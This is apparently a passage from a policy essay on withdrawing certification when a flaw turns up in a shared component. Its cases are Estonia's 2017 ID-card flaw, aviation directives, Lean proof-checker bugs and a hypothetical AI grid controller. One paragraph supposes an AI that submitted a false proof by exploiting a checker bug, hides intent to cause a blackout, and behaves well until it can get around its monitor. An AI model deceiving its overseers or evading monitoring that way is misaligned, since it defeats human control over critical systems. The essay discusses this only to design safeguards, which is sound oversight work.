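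Estonia released a software update on 25 October and suspended 760,000 cards from 3 November, 65 days after the researchers' warning. Cardholders could install the update at home or at a police service point. About 327,000 had done so within a month, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), and the authorities planned to revoke the remaining certificates permanently on 1 April 2018. The repair was possible because the cards already contained other cryptographic libraries, as RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) explains. The update switched the cards to elliptic-curve keys. (Infineon's elliptic-curve code later turned out to have the EUCLEAK flaw.)

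Estonia suspended the digital certificates on people's cards, not the security certificates for Infineon's chips. On 5 September, the day of RIA's announcement, Germany's information security agency issued a new five-year certificate for a chip with the affected version of the library (BSI 2017). The evaluation had included unspecified "adjustments regarding crypto security functionality", so the new certificate may already have excluded key generation. Two certificates later, BSI (2020) still let customers order the chip with either the old library or a new one, but certified RSA key generation only for the new one.

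Narrowing the certificate was reasonable, because the flaw affected only key generation. But it relied on every card maker noticing a remark in a table. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that 77 other certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on another Infineon chip with the flawed library. It also found that certified products typically continued to depend on a component for more than a year after the component's certificate ended.

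Finding the affected products was difficult too. *sec-certs* started from the products in the June memo and followed references between certificates. It found over 100 certificates, but not the one for Estonia's card, which used a different chip with the same library. An AI regulator's records of checker versions should therefore also cover the specification, world model and shared libraries behind each certificate.

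### Orders to a whole fleet

Aviation authorities use airworthiness directives, legal orders that forbid anyone to fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. EASA (2026) attributes the underlying weakness to a software update in an onboard computer. On 28 November EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the computer before the next flight, in most cases by restoring the previous software. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, which took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

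EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, shows that such an order can be flexible. An airline may fly an unrepaired aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop, and has seven days to amend the flight manual. EASA can also approve other ways to comply. It consulted the public on the new version in April, months after the emergency order took effect. FAA (2026) describes a matching US order, issued on the same day as EASA's and sent to every known American owner and operator.

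An AI regulator would need a similar power to act first and consult later, and to set different deadlines for different dangers. Going back to an earlier version would not always work. Brossard lists every version of Lean up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable to the July bug, so no earlier kernel was safe.

### Fast patches and slow approval

Lean's developers had a fix for that bug within an hour of the report. Certification is much slower. An aviation tool's qualification is tied to one version, and *Chain of trust* points out that under Common Criteria, any significant update to a certified product leads to another formal evaluation. Getting a certificate can take months or years. *sec-certs* describes one product that was certified with three vulnerabilities that were already public. Its makers fixed them three years later.

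Acting quickly also has risks, because the first patch may fix only part of the problem. After Trail of Bits reported the text-function flaw in Lean, a developer proposed a fix in about 90 minutes, and the team adopted it about three hours after the report. That fix dealt with a memory problem, but the mismatch that allowed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took another developer five days to fix. A regulator that approved the first patch and reopened certification that afternoon would still have accepted false proofs from anyone allowed to use compiled code.

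The regulator could approve a fix the same day if it only makes the kernel reject more proofs. Other changes could get temporary emergency approval. The regulator's engineers would review the change, try the known exploits and rerun the archive of accepted proofs, then approve the new version for perhaps 60 days. The approval would lapse if the full evidence wasn't ready by then. The change might still add a new bug, and someone who wanted to insert a weakness might wait for an emergency, when reviewers are in a hurry.

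Keeping two different checkers approved would make a withdrawal less urgent to fix, because one could stay in use while engineers repaired the other. Sometimes both would need repair, as with the false Collatz proof, so a third checker in reserve would be worth its cost. Approving an old and a new version of the same checker is less useful. It gives developers time to switch, but after a soundness bug the regulator should immediately stop accepting new proofs checked with the old version.

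Expiry dates would eventually remove a world model that nobody had updated, even if the regulator was reluctant to withdraw it. Common Criteria certificates last five years, and Germany and the Netherlands require a fresh evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certified part of a layered product. Janovsky and colleagues found that about 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates broke the 18-month rule, compared with 23% of German ones. Expiry dates wouldn't help in an emergency, and the regulator should stagger them so that large numbers of controllers don't need new certificates at the same time.

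### Halting the grid controller

Suppose the regulator learns that the grid's two largest power stations share a cause of failure that M left out. The controller can't cope with losing both, so the chance of a blackout is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the certified limit. Repairing the model, the controller and the proof will take 90 days. The regulator has three options, here with invented risks for the first and last:

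| Response | Chance of a blackout per hour | Chance over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the AI and return to human operators with older software | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3% |
| Leave the AI running unchanged | 10⁻⁵ | 2.1% |
| Monitored fallback | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% |

In the monitored fallback, the AI keeps running, but the grid operator pays for enough extra reserve to survive the loss of both stations. A simpler controller takes over if the frequency leaves a narrow band. With these figures, halting the AI would be the most dangerous choice, even though the AI no longer meets its legal limit. A law that automatically switched off every system without a valid proof would force the regulator to halt the AI anyway.

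The answer changes if the regulator finds that the controller's proof exploited a bug in the checker. The figures in the table assume that failures are accidental, but someone who submitted a false proof may be hiding something. If the regulator saw more than about a 4% chance that the AI would deliberately cause a blackout within the 90 days, halting it would be safer than leaving it unchanged. A monitored fallback might not help, because a capable AI could behave well until it found a way around the monitor.

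A halt is only possible if something else can run the grid. Operators who haven't controlled it for years may be slow or make mistakes, so the regulator should require regular drills with the AI off. Estonia had a partial substitute in mobile-ID, which still worked for digital services while people's cards were suspended. But RIA concluded that for most of the nearly 5,000 services that relied on the card, going back to handwritten signatures and face-to-face checks was no longer acceptable.

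### Who pays, and who hesitates

Regulators would probably hesitate to halt a system that hospitals or grids depended on. On 5 September 2017, with local elections approaching in which people could vote online with their ID cards, RIA said the risk was "not enough to cancel the cards", according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Estonian eID article* (2017). Estonia suspended the cards only after it had an update to offer. The delay was defensible because nobody had reported an attack, and an early suspension would have cut people off from electronic prescriptions and banking. It was also risky, because attacks were getting cheaper. By November, two cryptographers thought that graphics cards might bring the energy cost of breaking a key down to $2,000, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

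EASA's order took effect within a day, but most airlines needed only a few hours to comply. The two cases suggest that regulators act sooner when a repair or substitute is ready, which is a good reason to require a tested fallback before a controller first goes into service.

Money may also make them hesitate. In the grid example, 900 megawatts of extra reserve for 90 days would cost about €19 million at an invented price of €10 per megawatt per hour. If the regulator had to pay, it would have a reason to play down the flaw. If the developer had to pay, an honest company would lose money over an error in a model that the regulator had approved, and might keep quiet about the next one it found. Recovering the money from a supplier can be slow, and the amount recovered may be small. Estonia sought €1.5 million from Gemalto over the 2017 flaw (ERR News, *PPA say no to ID card compromise*), or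 about €2 per affected card.

A fund paid for by a levy on all certified systems would be fairer, because they all benefit from sharing the component. It could pay for extra reserve and temporary staff while developers wrote new proofs. It might leave companies to cover the first week themselves, to encourage them to prepare, and it should pay nothing to a developer that concealed or exploited the flaw.
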